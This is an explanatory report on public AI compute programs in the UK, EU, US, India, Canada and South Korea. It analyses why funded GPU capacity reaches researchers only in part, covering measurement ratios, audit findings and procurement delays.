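# Why public compute programs for AI research deliver less capacity than they fund

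## What public compute programs are and who they serve

A public compute program uses public money to give chosen groups, usually university researchers or small firms, access to computing power. The UK, the European Union, the United States, India and Canada all run such programs for AI work. Some buy supercomputers and let researchers apply for time on them, and others pay part of the bill when a researcher or firm rents from a private company. *Computing Commons* (Davies and Vipra 2025), a study for the Ada Lovelace Institute, traces the practice back to the state supercomputers of the late twentieth century, which were used for weather forecasting, climate research and national security. AI has since brought in new money and new users. Researchers often get less computing than the budget would buy, for reasons that depend on how the state provides it.

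### Why AI research needs GPUs

Training an AI model consists mostly of repeatedly multiplying very large grids of numbers. A central processing unit (CPU), the main chip in an ordinary computer, does a few of these calculations at a time. A graphics processing unit (GPU), which engineers first designed to draw video-game images, does thousands at once, and most AI work now runs on GPUs. People also usually need GPUs to test an existing model, study its inner workings or adapt it to a new task, and the larger models need several GPUs at a time.

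Programs measure access in GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one GPU used for one hour. A team uses 15,360 GPU-hours whether it runs 64 GPUs for ten days or eight GPUs for eighty days. A project's award, which some programs call an allocation, is the hours or money that a program grants it. India's government told parliament in August 2026 that it had approved 237 projects for about 9.3 million GPU-hours, according to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). That averages about 39,000 hours a project, or what four or five GPUs provide running nonstop for a year. A new chip does far more work in an hour than an old one, so GPU-hour totals from different programs are only roughly comparable.

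Few universities can buy many of these chips. Texas A&M University is spending $45 million on a machine with 760 Nvidia GPUs, or about $59,000 per GPU, including its share of the rest of the system. Shu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Survey of HPC in US Research Institutions*, expect it to be among the most powerful AI machines at any North American university. (HPC stands for high-performance computing, or supercomputing.) In 2022, Meta already had 6,080 older-generation GPUs in a single research cluster.

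The gap in computing capacity between universities and companies is growing. Across the institutions that Shu and colleagues surveyed, capacity rose by about 18% a year at universities, 43% at national laboratories and 78% in industry. At those rates, the ratio of industry to university capacity grows by about half every year. National programs have not closed the gap. In *Building Public Compute for the Age of AI*, Nagar and Eaves (2025) calculated that the main US program for researchers offered the equivalent of roughly 5,000 Nvidia H100 chips for the whole country.

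Nagar and Eaves explain the shortage as a public goods problem. A university produces knowledge that anyone can use but earns little from it directly, so it cannot pay for chips from that income as a company can. Sahdev (2026), in *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half*, doubts that governments should spend so much on the problem. He argues that the cost of reaching any given level of AI capability falls steeply each year without public help, so a subsidy mostly brings that capability a few years sooner, and India would do better to spend on data. His argument holds for a fixed level of capability, and a startup with modest needs might well wait. But academics who study the newest models have no fixed level to wait for, because companies keep making larger models.

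### From a research cloud to running programs

In 2020, Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence and 21 other research universities called for a US "national research cloud", a shared pool of computing power for academics. Congress took up the idea in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which became law in January 2021. The act ordered a task force to plan a National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, or NAIRR.

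While the task force was starting work, a Stanford team published its own design. In *Building a National AI Research Resource*, Ho, King and colleagues (2021) framed the main decision as "make or buy", meaning the government could build its own machines or rent time from commercial cloud companies. On hardware costs alone, they wrote, owning is cheaper when demand is close to continuous. A state that keeps its chips busy only half the time can easily lose that saving. Commercial clouds are quicker to expand and come with software that AI researchers already know. The team recommended starting with subsidized cloud time while testing public machines. It disclosed that Stanford had lobbied for the task force and that its institute takes money and computing credits from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, among others.

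In January 2023, the NAIRR Task Force published the official plan, *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem*, which estimated a cost of $2.6 billion over six years, including $2.25 billion for computing, data and other resources. It called for a new $750 million investment every two years to keep the equipment current. The National Science Foundation (NSF), the main US funder of basic research outside medicine, instead began in January 2024 with a pilot built on existing machines and company donations.

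The pilot was due to end in January 2026. GovExec's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure* (2026) reported in September that NSF is turning it into a permanent program, with an operations center under two university supercomputing centers. A month earlier, NSF opened a separate $100 million program that will first support ten regional hubs, according to Bennet's *NSF Launches $100M Program to Expand Regional AI Research Infrastructure* (2026).

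### Four ways for a state to provide compute

The UK and the EU run their public compute programs on machines they own. The UK's AI Research Resource began with two machines, Cambridge University's Dawn and Bristol University's Isambard-AI, and the government has promised to make it twenty times larger by 2030 (Salmon, 2026, *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs*). The EU works through the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, set up in 2018 to buy supercomputers for shared use across the continent. The EU budget and the participating countries each pay half the cost, EU-based researchers get half the machine time, and member states decide who gets the rest (Davies and Vipra, 2024, *Mapping global approaches to public compute*). Research projects use the machines for free.

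Through NAIRR, NSF pools existing federal supercomputers, including machines at the Oak Ridge laboratory in Tennessee, with cloud credits and other resources that companies such as Microsoft and Nvidia donate. Nagar and Eaves counted 26 corporate and nonprofit partners in the pilot. A researcher applies to one program and receives time on one of many systems. This lets the government start without a large purchase, but the size of the pool depends on what the partners choose to contribute.

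India subsidizes GPU rental for startups and researchers through the IndiaAI Mission, which the cabinet approved in March 2024. Private data-center companies bid to supply the GPUs, and the state covers part of the price, so users pay about ₹65 an hour, less than one US dollar. Fourteen companies had won bids by October 2026, according to Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026), though the government counted 15 in August. The companies own the chips and, as that headline suggests, can look for other customers.

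Canada's AI Compute Access Fund reimburses firms, selected through a competition, for part of their cloud computing costs. Each firm signs its own contract with a cloud provider and must show that the contract is active before the government will finalize the funding agreement, according to *AI Compute Access Fund*, the program page of Canada's industry department (ISED). *Feds will now pay 80 percent of costs* (Riehl, 2026) reports that the government covers up to 50% of the bill, or up to 80% if the provider is Canadian-owned. Under this cost-sharing rule, a firm with a C$1 million project on a Canadian-owned cloud must pay at least C$200,000 itself.

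| Program | Form of support | Headline budget or capacity | Eligible users | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Research Resource | Time on state-funded supercomputers | £250 million first stage; over £1 billion pledged for expansion | Academia, industry, public sector | Salmon |
| EuroHPC (EU) | Time on jointly owned supercomputers | About €7 billion, 2021–2027 | Researchers and public bodies; firms that publish their results | Nagar and Eaves |
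| NAIRR (US) | Time on pooled public machines; donated credits | Roughly 5,000 H100 equivalents in 2025 | Researchers, educators, students, nonprofits, some small firms | Nagar and Eaves |
| IndiaAI Mission | Subsidized rental from private suppliers | Over 38,000 GPUs; ₹10,372 crore (₹103.7 billion) for the whole mission | Startups and researchers | Sahdev |
| AI Compute Access Fund (Canada) | Part-payment of firms' cloud bills | C$1 billion | Firms with under 500 employees that have revenue or Series A finance | Riehl |

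The headline figures cover different things. Compute takes a little over 40% of the Indian sum, and the rest goes to six other lines of spending, while the Canadian sum is all for cloud bills. The risks also differ. Davies and Vipra warn that large state-owned projects are hard to coordinate and specify, since officials must choose hardware in advance, and that rental subsidies may simply pass public money to the cloud companies that already dominate the market.

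### Who the users are

Ho and colleagues proposed giving access first to university faculty and their students, and to government agencies willing to share data. The NAIRR Task Force also included nonprofits, state and tribal agencies, and small firms with federal research grants. European programs do more to attract industry. Nagar and Eaves think American startups can rely on private investors, which would leave more of the limited public compute for universities. That argument is weaker where venture capital is scarce.

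Users of public compute programs have different needs. Davies and Vipra, who interviewed more than 20 policymakers and experts, heard that traditional scientific users need big machines built for simulation, while most AI researchers and startups need small clusters of GPUs for development work, along with good software and technical help. This evidence comes from interviews rather than usage data, but it is consistent with the average Indian award of four or five GPUs for a year.

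Small firms also want chips on demand, because a company with customers waiting cannot easily apply for time on a shared machine and then queue for it. EuroHPC requires companies to publish their results, which may put off a firm whose product depends on keeping them secret. Canada's fund has no such rule, but it requires revenue or Series A finance (a startup's first large round of venture capital), which shuts out the youngest companies.

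Public bodies tend to want compute for one particular application and to have strict rules on security and data. IANS's *Gujarat rolls out state-wide GPU framework to support AI projects* (2026) reported that the Indian state set up shared GPU access in September 2026 for government departments, institutions and selected startups. A department that handles health or tax records may be unable to use a machine designed for open science, even when it has free time.

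AI safety researchers, who study how AI systems fail or cause harm and how to prevent it, don't fit neatly into these groups. The NAIRR Task Force named safety, auditing and testing among the fields that wider access could open up. Many of these researchers work in small nonprofits without a university's computing staff, yet the behavior they study may appear only in large models. They often need many GPUs for a short time soon after a new model comes out, so annual application rounds suit them poorly.

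### Idle capacity and unmet demand

A program can fall short in two ways. Idle capacity means chips or money that the state has made available but nobody is using. Unmet demand means eligible people ask for computing and get too little or none.

The evidence for unmet demand is strong in the United States, where the number of researchers who rely on shared computing and the cost of hardware are both rising faster than public investment, according to the National Academies' *NSF Cyberinfrastructure in an Age of Change and Challenge*. India seems more likely to have idle capacity. The hours its government had approved for those 237 projects by August 2026 would occupy a pool of 38,000 GPUs for about ten days. This overstates the idle capacity, because the government also backs 20 proposals for large models, which ANI lists separately, and because suppliers can rent spare chips elsewhere.

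A compute program can have unmet demand and uncommitted money at the same time, as Canada's did. Demand far exceeded the fund's original C$300 million, and the government added C$700 million. By late November 2026, it had committed a little over C$118 million to 89 firms, though some of the remaining money had only recently been added.

Unused capacity also costs some programs more than others. If a Canadian firm never claims its award, the money stays in the treasury. A state-owned GPU loses value every month even if nobody uses it, and its full cost still appears in the accounts as spent.

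## How to measure whether funded capacity reaches researchers

An auditor can find out how much of a program's computing reached researchers by measuring the amount left at each stage from the budget to a running job and dividing it by the amount at the previous stage. The early stages are measured in money and the later ones in GPU-hours.

### The chain from budget to job

Money goes through four stages. A minister announces a sum, but the announcement doesn't authorize anyone to spend it. The legislature then budgets some or all of it, usually one year at a time. Officials commit the money when they sign a contract or grant agreement, and it counts as paid when it leaves the treasury. The absorption rate is the share of the budgeted money that a program has paid out by a given date, calculated as (committed ÷ budgeted) × (paid ÷ committed).

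It matters who receives the payment. The EU's auditors count money from the EU's pandemic recovery fund as absorbed once the European Commission has paid it to member states, according to IEU Monitoring (2024). But MNI's *EU Auditors Warn On NGEU Absorption Delays* reported that only about half of the €213 billion transferred by the end of 2023 had reached its final recipients.

The money then has to buy GPU-hours. If the price turns out 25% higher than planned, the same budget buys a fifth fewer hours. After that, hours can drop out at four more points. A chip may arrive late (installed ÷ funded), or the operator may reserve it for other kinds of science (open ÷ installed). The program may not grant all the open hours to projects (awarded ÷ open), and projects may not run jobs for all the hours they hold (used ÷ awarded). The delivered share is the product of these ratios:

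Delivered share = (installed ÷ funded) × (open ÷ installed) × (awarded ÷ open) × (used ÷ awarded)

Multiplying the ratios in the chain cancels the middle quantities and leaves used hours divided by funded hours. Utilization measures only the last ratio, used hours divided by open hours, so a center can truthfully report 95% utilization when half the chips it paid for are not yet installed.

Canada's AI Compute Access Fund reimburses spending on computing, so a payment from it is fairly good evidence that somebody used that computing, whereas a payment for a supercomputer shows only that the state has bought one.

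### A worked example

Suppose a government funds 1,000 GPUs for a year of 8,760 hours, or 8.76 million GPU-hours. Deliveries run late, so only 80% of those hours are delivered, which could mean 800 GPUs all year or all 1,000 from mid-March. Every installed GPU is open to AI users. The program awards 60% of the open hours to projects, which use 60% of what they receive.

| Stage | Share of previous stage | GPU-hours left | GPU-hours lost |
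|---|---|---|---|
| Funded | n/a | 8.76 million | n/a |
| Installed | 80% | 7.01 million | 1.75 million |
| Open to AI users | 100% | 7.01 million | 0 |
| Awarded | 60% | 4.20 million | 2.80 million |
| Used | 60% | 2.52 million | 1.68 million |

Researchers get 28.8% of the funded hours, as much as 288 GPUs would provide running nonstop. Utilization is 36%.

Awarding loses the most hours, partly because it comes before use and so has more hours to lose. A better test of how much each step matters is to calculate the delivered share with only that step made perfect. Perfect installation would raise the share to 36%, while perfect awarding or perfect use would each raise it to 48%, so awarding and use matter equally. Raising both awarding and use to 80% would bring the share to 51%. An operator who can't perfect any one step should therefore make moderate improvements to several.

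In this example, a chip counts as "used" when a job holds it, even though it may be doing very little. For *FAIR-Compute*, Zachariadis, Sayed and colleagues (2026) interviewed seven British organizations that run, fund or oversee research computing. The gap between reserving a machine and doing useful work on it came up in every interview with an operator. The team calls the reserved share "occupancy" and the share doing useful work "utilisation". Almost all centers charge projects for the hours they reserve, which the team thinks rewards projects for requesting too much. If jobs in the example kept their GPUs busy half the time, the useful share would be 14.4%.

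The chain also leaves out researchers the program turned away, so an auditor has to count requests separately. In its 2025 competition for academic computing time, the Digital Research Alliance of Canada (2025) awarded 31% of the GPU time researchers requested and 84% of the ordinary computing time. Averaging the two would have hidden the GPU shortage.

### How headline figures mislead

The most common mistake is to treat a count from early in the chain as a measure of the capacity that reaches researchers. India's government told parliament in March 2026 that it had "onboarded" 38,231 GPUs, meaning that private suppliers had agreed to offer them (IANS, *IndiaAI Mission onboards 38,000 GPUs, 190 projects approved*, 2026). That same month, Telecom Live's *Underused GPUs raise questions about IndiaAI capacity build-out* (2026) put the share in use at a fifth.

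Other figures include chips that AI researchers share with scientists in other fields. The US Department of Energy gives 60% of the available time on its largest machines at the Argonne and Oak Ridge laboratories to projects from across science and engineering, 75 of them in 2026 (Oak Ridge National Laboratory, 2026). Some of those projects use AI, but counting the whole machine as AI capacity would overstate what AI researchers receive. Overlap between programs can also inflate the total. *Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot* (Michael and Middelkoop, 2025) explains that some machines in the NAIRR pilot also belong to ACCESS, the National Science Foundation's general program for sharing out supercomputer time, so adding the two programs together counts the same GPUs twice.

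Comparisons of funding figures mislead when the figures cover different periods. By February 2026 the agency that runs the IndiaAI Mission had received ₹401 crore, according to veda.ng, a personal website that took the figure from a parliamentary reply. That is 3.9% of the mission's five-year budget, but fewer than two of the five years had passed. In the 2024–25 financial year, the agency received about an eighth of that year's revised budget. Both shares are low, but the annual one is three times higher. Canada's percentage also depends on which total is used, since its fund's commitments by late November come to 39% of the original fund and 12% of the enlarged one.

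A project that receives a year's worth of hours in January and uses them steadily will have used a quarter of them by the end of March. An auditor who divides all hours used by all hours awarded on that date will conclude that the program is failing when nothing is wrong. Following the awards made in one round until they expire is safer.

Even a well-run machine loses some hours. Argonne National Laboratory reports that its Polaris supercomputer was available for 97.7% of 2024, or 99.6% by a measure that by convention excludes planned maintenance. Utilization was 94.7%. If that covers only the hours when the machine was up, as is usual, jobs used about 92.5% of its capacity over the full year, which is close to the most any program should expect.

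### The NAIRR pilot's 5,000 GPUs

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) estimated in 2024 that the machines in the NAIRR pilot had a combined speed of 3.77 exaFLOPS, or 3.77 billion billion calculations a second.

CSET counted the chips in six publicly funded computing resources and looked up each type's speed at half precision, the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI. It multiplied the counts by the speeds and added up the results. An H100 performs about 750 trillion of these calculations a second, so the total equals roughly 5,000 H100s.

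This is a peak speed, which the machines would reach only if every chip were fully busy, but an early version of CSET's post called it the compute "available". In August 2024 CSET revised the post to include the time that the pilot had awarded to AI projects, about 3.3 million GPU-hours or node-hours. (A node is one of the computers that make up a supercomputer, and often holds several GPUs.) CSET multiplied each machine's speed by the share of the machine that projects had received and by how long they had it, which gave a total of about 3.2 × 10²⁴ calculations. The total omits 750,000 of the hours, because the pilot had not tied them to a particular machine.

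Dividing the awarded calculations by the peak speed gives about 850,000 seconds, or just under ten days. So in roughly its first five months, the pilot awarded as much computing as 135 H100s could do in a year, compared with the headline figure of 5,000. The other hours were not necessarily idle, because according to CSET many of the machines were already near capacity and also served non-AI research, so the pilot had only part of their time. The headline figure therefore counts installed chips, and most of the loss probably came at the "open to AI users" link. CSET could not show how many of the awarded hours researchers used.

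The estimate also depended heavily on Summit, an Oak Ridge National Laboratory supercomputer whose more than 27,000 older GPUs supplied 87.5% of the total. Projects could use Summit only if they needed at least a fifth of the machine, or about 5,500 GPUs at once, which ruled out most academic AI work. The laboratory had kept Summit running through 2024 partly to supply NAIRR, and it was due to retire that November, as Data Center Dynamics' *Oak Ridge National Laboratory to retire Summit supercomputer in November 2024* reported. Without Summit, CSET's total falls to about 625 H100 equivalents.

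Newer machines have filled part of the gap. The list that Michael and Middelkoop presented in September 2025 includes 1,360 GPUs of the H100 generation in federally supported systems, and the older chips on it would add several hundred H100 equivalents. The list also marks the Amazon and Google clouds and one Nvidia cloud as "on pause". Unless the remaining donations were very large, the pilot had well under 5,000 H100 equivalents, the figure Nagar and Eaves gave for 2025.

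CSET acknowledges that it also did not check whether each machine had enough memory to hold a large model or a network suited to AI training. Frontera, the second-largest contributor to CSET's total, has 17,000 CPUs and only 360 GPUs, and companies rarely train AI on CPUs. Measuring at half precision also changes the total a great deal. Summit accounts for about 3.3 exaFLOPS in CSET's total but is rated at 0.149 exaFLOPS on the Top500 list of the world's fastest supercomputers, which tests machines with 64-bit arithmetic. Both figures are correct, so a program can make its capacity look larger by reporting the half-precision one.

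### Why fast spending is not success

A program can score well on every ratio above and still waste public money. For example, spending from the EU's €346 billion regional development funds for 2007–2013 started late, and governments came under pressure to use the money before it expired. By the start of 2018 they had drawn 97.2% of it. According to the European Court of Auditors' *Using Cohesion funds money should not become an end in itself* (2018), they did this partly by putting EU money into projects that national governments had already funded. This raised the share drawn, but those projects might well have gone ahead without EU money.

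Additionality is the part of a subsidized activity that would not have happened without the subsidy. Suppose 70% of the 2.52 million GPU-hours delivered by the hypothetical program above went to academics who had no other way to get GPUs. The program then added 1.77 million hours. Now suppose a second program of the same size serves established firms and delivers 90% of its funded hours, or 7.88 million. If the firms would have rented 80% of that computing anyway, the second program added only 1.58 million hours, slightly fewer than the first, even though it delivered about three times as many.

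Usage logs can't show whether a program gave recipients computing they would not otherwise have had. A program can get some idea by checking a year later whether rejected applicants found computing elsewhere.

A program is right to leave money unspent when the remaining applicants would have paid for the computing themselves. It can also be right to do so when good projects aren't ready and the money can be saved for them. If computing keeps getting cheaper, as Sahdev expects, a grant or voucher program can probably buy more by waiting a year. Waiting isn't justified if the money expires at the end of the year, or if it is unspent because eligible researchers gave up on the application form.

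An idle GPU that the state already owns is much harder to defend. The extra cost of running a job on it is mostly electricity. At DiRAC, the UK's supercomputing service for theoretical physics, astronomy and cosmology, electricity accounts for roughly £2 million of a £5.5 million annual operating budget, according to Zachariadis and colleagues. A project of modest value is therefore usually worth running on a chip that would otherwise be idle.

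Full utilization is still a poor target. A researcher who needs 200 GPUs the week a new model comes out can get them only if the operator keeps some free or can interrupt other jobs. Zachariadis and colleagues simulated a busy machine on which some results lost value with delay, and found that a schedule could keep the chips well used and still lose much of the scientific value. Allen and Taufer (2026) argue in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* that making research funding totals a target risks rewarding skill at winning grants over good research. The same could happen to a compute program if ministers judged it on GPU-hours alone.

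### What an auditor should request

Some of this information is hard to get. Zachariadis and colleagues asked British centers for anonymized job records in 2026, and none could release them on workable terms before the project ended. They want every center to record the same data for each job, and estimate that setting up the system would take a year and about £140,000. An auditor should ask for the following figures, all covering the same period:

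- Money announced, budgeted, committed and paid in each financial year, with computing separate from other spending and payments to intermediaries separate from payments to suppliers or users.
- The number of GPUs of each model that the program has contracted, received and put into service, with the date each batch began running jobs.
- The hours each machine was running, counting planned maintenance as lost time, and the hours that its operator reserved for non-AI users or for other programs.
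- The GPU-hours that applicants requested and received in each round, separate from CPU time, with the reasons for every refusal.
- The hours each project used by the time its award expired. As a yardstick, DiRAC reviews small projects that use less than 50% and large ones that use less than 80%.
- How busy the GPUs were while jobs held them.
- The share of hours that went to each type of institution. Researchers at the top tier of US research universities took about three-quarters of the time on national academic machines between 2014 and 2023, according to Allen and Taufer.
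- What applicants said they would do without the award, and what the rejected ones did.

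## Getting machines bought and installed

A government that buys its own supercomputer gets no GPU-hours from it until the machine opens. National machines usually open three to five years after the funding arrives, according to the University of Bristol's *Inside the UK’s most powerful AI supercomputer*. Bristol has a reason to overstate the usual wait, because it runs Isambard-AI, which opened much faster. But the EU's largest machine also took more than three years.

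### The steps from budget to first job

EuroHPC, the EU's supercomputing body, needs the agreement of many governments before it can buy anything. The European Commission, 37 participating states and three private members sit on its board, according to EuroHPC's *The EuroHPC Supercomputing Infrastructure*. Once the board has approved a purchase, EuroHPC invites computing centers to offer a site. An applicant must show that it has the space, electricity and cooling, and that its government will pay a share of the cost.

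After choosing a host, EuroHPC signs an agreement with it and runs a tender for the machine. The winning supplier builds the system while the host prepares the site. Once it is installed, the operator carries out acceptance tests, which require the machine to run a set of agreed programs at the promised speed without breaking down. Selected users often try it during this period, and everyone else can apply for time when it opens.

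Programs pay most of a machine's price long after officials sign the contract. Suppose a center signs a €200 million contract in January, pays 20% in advance and pays the rest when the machine passes its tests two years later. At the end of the first year, the center has committed the whole price but paid only a fifth of it, even though the project is on time. A low payment rate is therefore weak evidence of trouble. A low commitment rate is more worrying, because if officials don't sign contracts this year, the machines won't arrive in two or three years.

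### Why EuroHPC committed so little in 2024

EuroHPC buys supercomputers largely with money from Digital Europe, an EU program for computing infrastructure and digital skills. In 2024 it committed 22% of its Digital Europe investment budget, down from 89% in 2023, according to the European Court of Auditors' *Annual report on EU joint undertakings for the 2024 financial year* (2025). The EU sets a separate yearly budget for payments, of which EuroHPC paid out 19%, compared with 18% the year before.

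The auditors' main explanation is a change of plan. In June 2024, EU governments gave EuroHPC the new job of setting up AI Factories, supercomputers for AI with staff who help startups and researchers use them. EuroHPC moved its available resources to the first calls for hosts. In December it selected seven hosts and awarded them about €765 million, including €653 million from Digital Europe. To do this, it canceled several other planned investments or postponed them to 2025–2027.

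The canceled and postponed projects produced no commitments in 2024, and their replacements had only just reached site selection. A host chosen in December has little time to sign contracts before the year ends, which is probably why such large awards raised the commitment rate so little. The switch can't fully explain the low spending, because the auditors had already criticized low Digital Europe spending in 2022 and 2023, before the first AI Factory call. AI researchers may well gain from the switch.

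Bills for large construction projects also come in slowly. The Chips Joint Undertaking, a sister body that supports semiconductor facilities, committed 99% of its budget in 2024 but paid 6% of its Digital Europe money, according to the European Parliament's *Discharge 2024* (2026). At EuroHPC, about 80% of payments in 2024 still went to projects from Horizon 2020, a research program whose budget period ended in 2020.

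EuroHPC was also short of staff. In 2021 the Commission gave it 39 extra posts, for a total of 54, to manage about €7 billion. EuroHPC was supposed to fill all the posts by the end of 2023, but 14 were still vacant a year later. That left at most 40 people, or at least €175 million of budget for each. Staff have to write each tender, negotiate with each host and check each claim before paying it. The auditors warned that the vacancies could delay planned work, but did not estimate by how much. EuroHPC still spent 95% of its staff budget, so the vacancies were not apparent from its spending.

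The effects of slow checking are easiest to see in EuroHPC's research grants. It paid out 27% of its 2024 budget for Horizon 2020 grants, down from 36% in 2023. It told the auditors that it was late in checking recipients' technical and financial reports and had moved the payments to 2025. It did not mention its vacancies in that explanation, though a short-staffed office is likely to fall behind on this work. The delay affected research projects waiting for their money but did not hold up machine purchases.

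EuroHPC's cash surplus grew from €840.7 million to €904.7 million during 2024. The surplus would cover more than three machines the size of Isambard-AI, for which the UK paid about £225 million, but EuroHPC presumably owes much of it on projects already under way.

### Money that was never likely to arrive

EuroHPC's €7 billion budget for 2021–2027 includes €900 million from its private members, which are industry associations. By the end of 2024 they had reported contributions of €2.8 million, or 0.3% of the target. Most of the gap comes from EuroHPC's rules, which let private members contribute only by covering part of the costs of innovation projects. They can't take part in buying supercomputers or setting up AI Factories, which make up about 70% of EuroHPC's activities. Innovation projects are about 3% of the remaining 30%.

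That leaves private members less than 1% of the activities, or roughly €60 million of a €7 billion budget, in which to contribute €900 million. The European Court of Auditors has pointed this out every year since 2021 and expects EuroHPC to keep missing the target unless the rules or the target change. The shortfall did not delay any supercomputer, because private members were never going to pay for one, but about 13% of the headline budget was unrealistic from the start.

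The participating states also appear far behind, having made 5% of their contributions by the end of 2024, compared with 29% for the EU. Some of that gap comes from accounting, because the figures leave out cash that states pay directly to contractors, and under the previous budget many states reported their spending only when a project was finished. The states' own contract records would be needed to determine how far behind they are.

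Paying suppliers early also carries risk. EuroHPC paid advances to a supplier that later disclosed financial trouble, and it estimated that it could lose up to €88.4 million. An advance raises the payment rate as soon as it is paid, even if the supplier never delivers a machine.

None of this was illegal. The auditors approved EuroHPC's accounts and payments even though it had left most of the year's budget unspent, and EuroHPC reported an error rate below 1% in its Horizon 2020 spending.

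Following these figures beyond 2024 will take more work because the auditors will no longer publish a separate opinion on each of the EU's twelve joint undertakings. Starting with the 2025 accounts, they will issue two combined statements, supported by reports on particular themes, according to the European Parliament. They are making the change partly because they are short of audit staff. EuroHPC published its 2025 activity report and final accounts on 30 June 2026, according to EuroHPC JU's *Publications* page. These are now the first place to check whether commitments recovered once the AI Factory hosts began signing contracts.

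### How Bristol opened Isambard-AI in under two years

EuroHPC has opened powerful machines despite its slow accounts. JUPITER, at the Jülich research center in Germany, was among the world's ten fastest supercomputers in November 2026, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026). It is useful to compare JUPITER with Isambard-AI because both use Nvidia's GH200 chip and they opened within about two months of each other.

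| Step | Isambard-AI (UK) | JUPITER (EU) |
|---|---|---|
| Government or EuroHPC names the site | September 2023 | June 2022 |
| Design final or supplier contract announced | Early 2024 | October 2023 |
| Full machine opens | July–August 2025 | September 2025 |
| Time from site to opening | About 23 months | About 39 months |
| GPUs | 5,448 | About 24,000 |

Bristol finished the design and installed a small first phase in early 2024. It prepared the main site in mid-2024, and early users began trial work on the first phase late that year. The remaining hardware arrived in early 2025. The machine passed its acceptance tests that summer and took its first regular users in August.

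The University of Bristol gives much of the credit to the modular data center, a set of prefabricated units that look like four large shipping containers joined together, with no offices or conventional building. A factory can make such units while workers prepare the site, whereas an ordinary building must be nearly complete before anyone can install a computer in it.

JUPITER weakens that explanation, because Jülich also used a modular data center. It took 23 months from the contract announcement to the opening, while Bristol gives "under 18 months" for its build phase, but JUPITER has more than four times as many chips. Most of the difference between the two projects came before construction. About 16 months passed between EuroHPC's choice of Jülich and the announcement of the supplier contract, while Bristol had a final design about half a year after it was named as the site.

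That stage was probably shorter in Bristol because the UK government was the only funder, so the project didn't have to wait for a second treasury, and because the university had already ordered a smaller machine, Isambard 3, from the same manufacturer, Hewlett Packard Enterprise. But a buyer with a favored supplier and a short deadline is in a weak position to bargain. EuroHPC's slower method gives more countries a chance to host and allows more time to compare offers.

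Early phases add less capacity than the timeline suggests. The first phase of Isambard-AI had 168 GPUs, about 3% of the final number. It was valuable mainly because staff and users could find faults and adapt their software before the rest arrived, so researchers could use the full machine soon after it opened.

EuroHPC's next large system, Alice Recoque, will take longer than either. In June 2023, EuroHPC chose the French-led group that will host the machine, its second of JUPITER's class, and it expects delivery in 2027. That wait of about four years is well within Bristol's estimate of the usual time.

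### When a new government cancels the money

Isambard-AI was already under construction when the UK changed government in July 2024, and it went ahead. In early August the new Labour government dropped £1.3 billion of inherited Conservative computing plans that existed mostly as announcements. The plans were about £800 million for a supercomputer at the University of Edinburgh and £500 million for expanding the AI Research Resource. Ministers said their predecessors had promised the money without putting it in the budget.

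Edinburgh had by then spent about £31 million on a building for the machine. In January 2025 the government adopted its target of expanding the AI Research Resource twentyfold, and in June it announced up to £750 million for a new Edinburgh supercomputer. The project lost about ten months and whatever progress the university had made with suppliers, and its new funding was slightly lower.

There was no loss against the approved budget, because the legislature had never provided the £1.3 billion. But researchers who had planned their work around the Edinburgh machine still had to wait.

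A program can reduce the risk of cancellation by signing its main contracts early in a parliament, because signed contracts are expensive to cancel. Signing in the last weeks before an election is harder to justify, since it commits the next government to a purchase it may have good reason to reject. Dividing a large purchase into stages that each work on their own is a fairer way to protect it. Isambard-AI, for example, was useful to researchers even though the planned expansion around it had been dropped.

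### When nobody bids

South Korea had the money and political support for a national AI computing center, but at first it couldn't find anyone to build it. The science ministry announced the project, worth up to 2 trillion won (about $1.4 billion), in January 2025. A new company, owned 51% by the state and 49% by private partners, would own the center. About a hundred firms and institutions registered interest, but the ministry had received no bids when the tender closed at the end of May. It reopened the tender for two weeks in June on the same terms and again received none.

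Companies had good reasons to stay away. They would have supplied almost half the capital while the state kept control. The state could later have required them to buy its shares, so they would have carried much of the risk of losses. The ministry also wanted Korean-made chips to supply half of the center's computing by 2030, although most AI developers write their software for Nvidia's GPUs. A company that accepted this condition might have struggled to find enough customers for the center.

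In September 2025, after a change of president, the government cut the state's share to below 30% and dropped both the buy-back requirement and the quota for Korean chips. In October a group led by Samsung SDS, Samsung's IT services company, submitted the only bid, for a site in the southwestern county of Haenam. The revised plan calls for 15,000 GPUs by 2028.

The failed rounds delayed the project by about five months, which is short compared with the time it takes to build a data center. The delay mattered less than what the government gave up, which was control of the company and a guaranteed market for Korean chipmakers. With only one bidder, it also had no competing offer to judge the price against. In hindsight, the two-week second round was a mistake, because nothing had changed that could persuade a company to bid. The ministry would have done better to ask the firms that had registered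 an interest why they hadn't made an offer.

### The EU's gigafactory call

The EU now needs private companies to do something similar on a much larger scale for its planned AI gigafactories. Each of these data centers would have around 100,000 advanced AI chips, about four times as many as the largest AI Factories will have. The Commission set out the idea in its AI Continent Action Plan in April 2025 and had received 76 expressions of interest by that summer.

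EuroHPC's founding law did not cover AI gigafactories, so governments first had to change it. They were still revising the text in late September 2025 (Council of the European Union, *Proposal for a Council Regulation on amending Regulation (EU) 2021/1173*, 2025). The formal call for bids opened on 30 July 2026 (Euronews, *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies*, 2026), more than 15 months after the action plan.

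Strong early interest persuaded officials to raise the number of sites to seven, according to Telecompaper's *EU opens tender for EUR 10 bln in funding for AI gigafactories*. The EU hopes to raise over €10 billion of public money, including matching funds from member states, and another €20 billion from private investors. *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* (Stan, 2026) reported that only about €1 billion was committed when the call opened. That is about a tenth of the public share and 3% of the €30 billion total.

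South Korea's experience is a reason to treat the 76 expressions of interest cautiously. A company can register interest with little commitment, but a bid commits it to invest billions on terms it may not like. EuroHPC's poor record with private contributions is less relevant, because its rules kept private members out of infrastructure, while the gigafactory call invites investors in. Investors will want to know who controls the site, how much of the capacity the public partners will take, and who pays if customers don't come.

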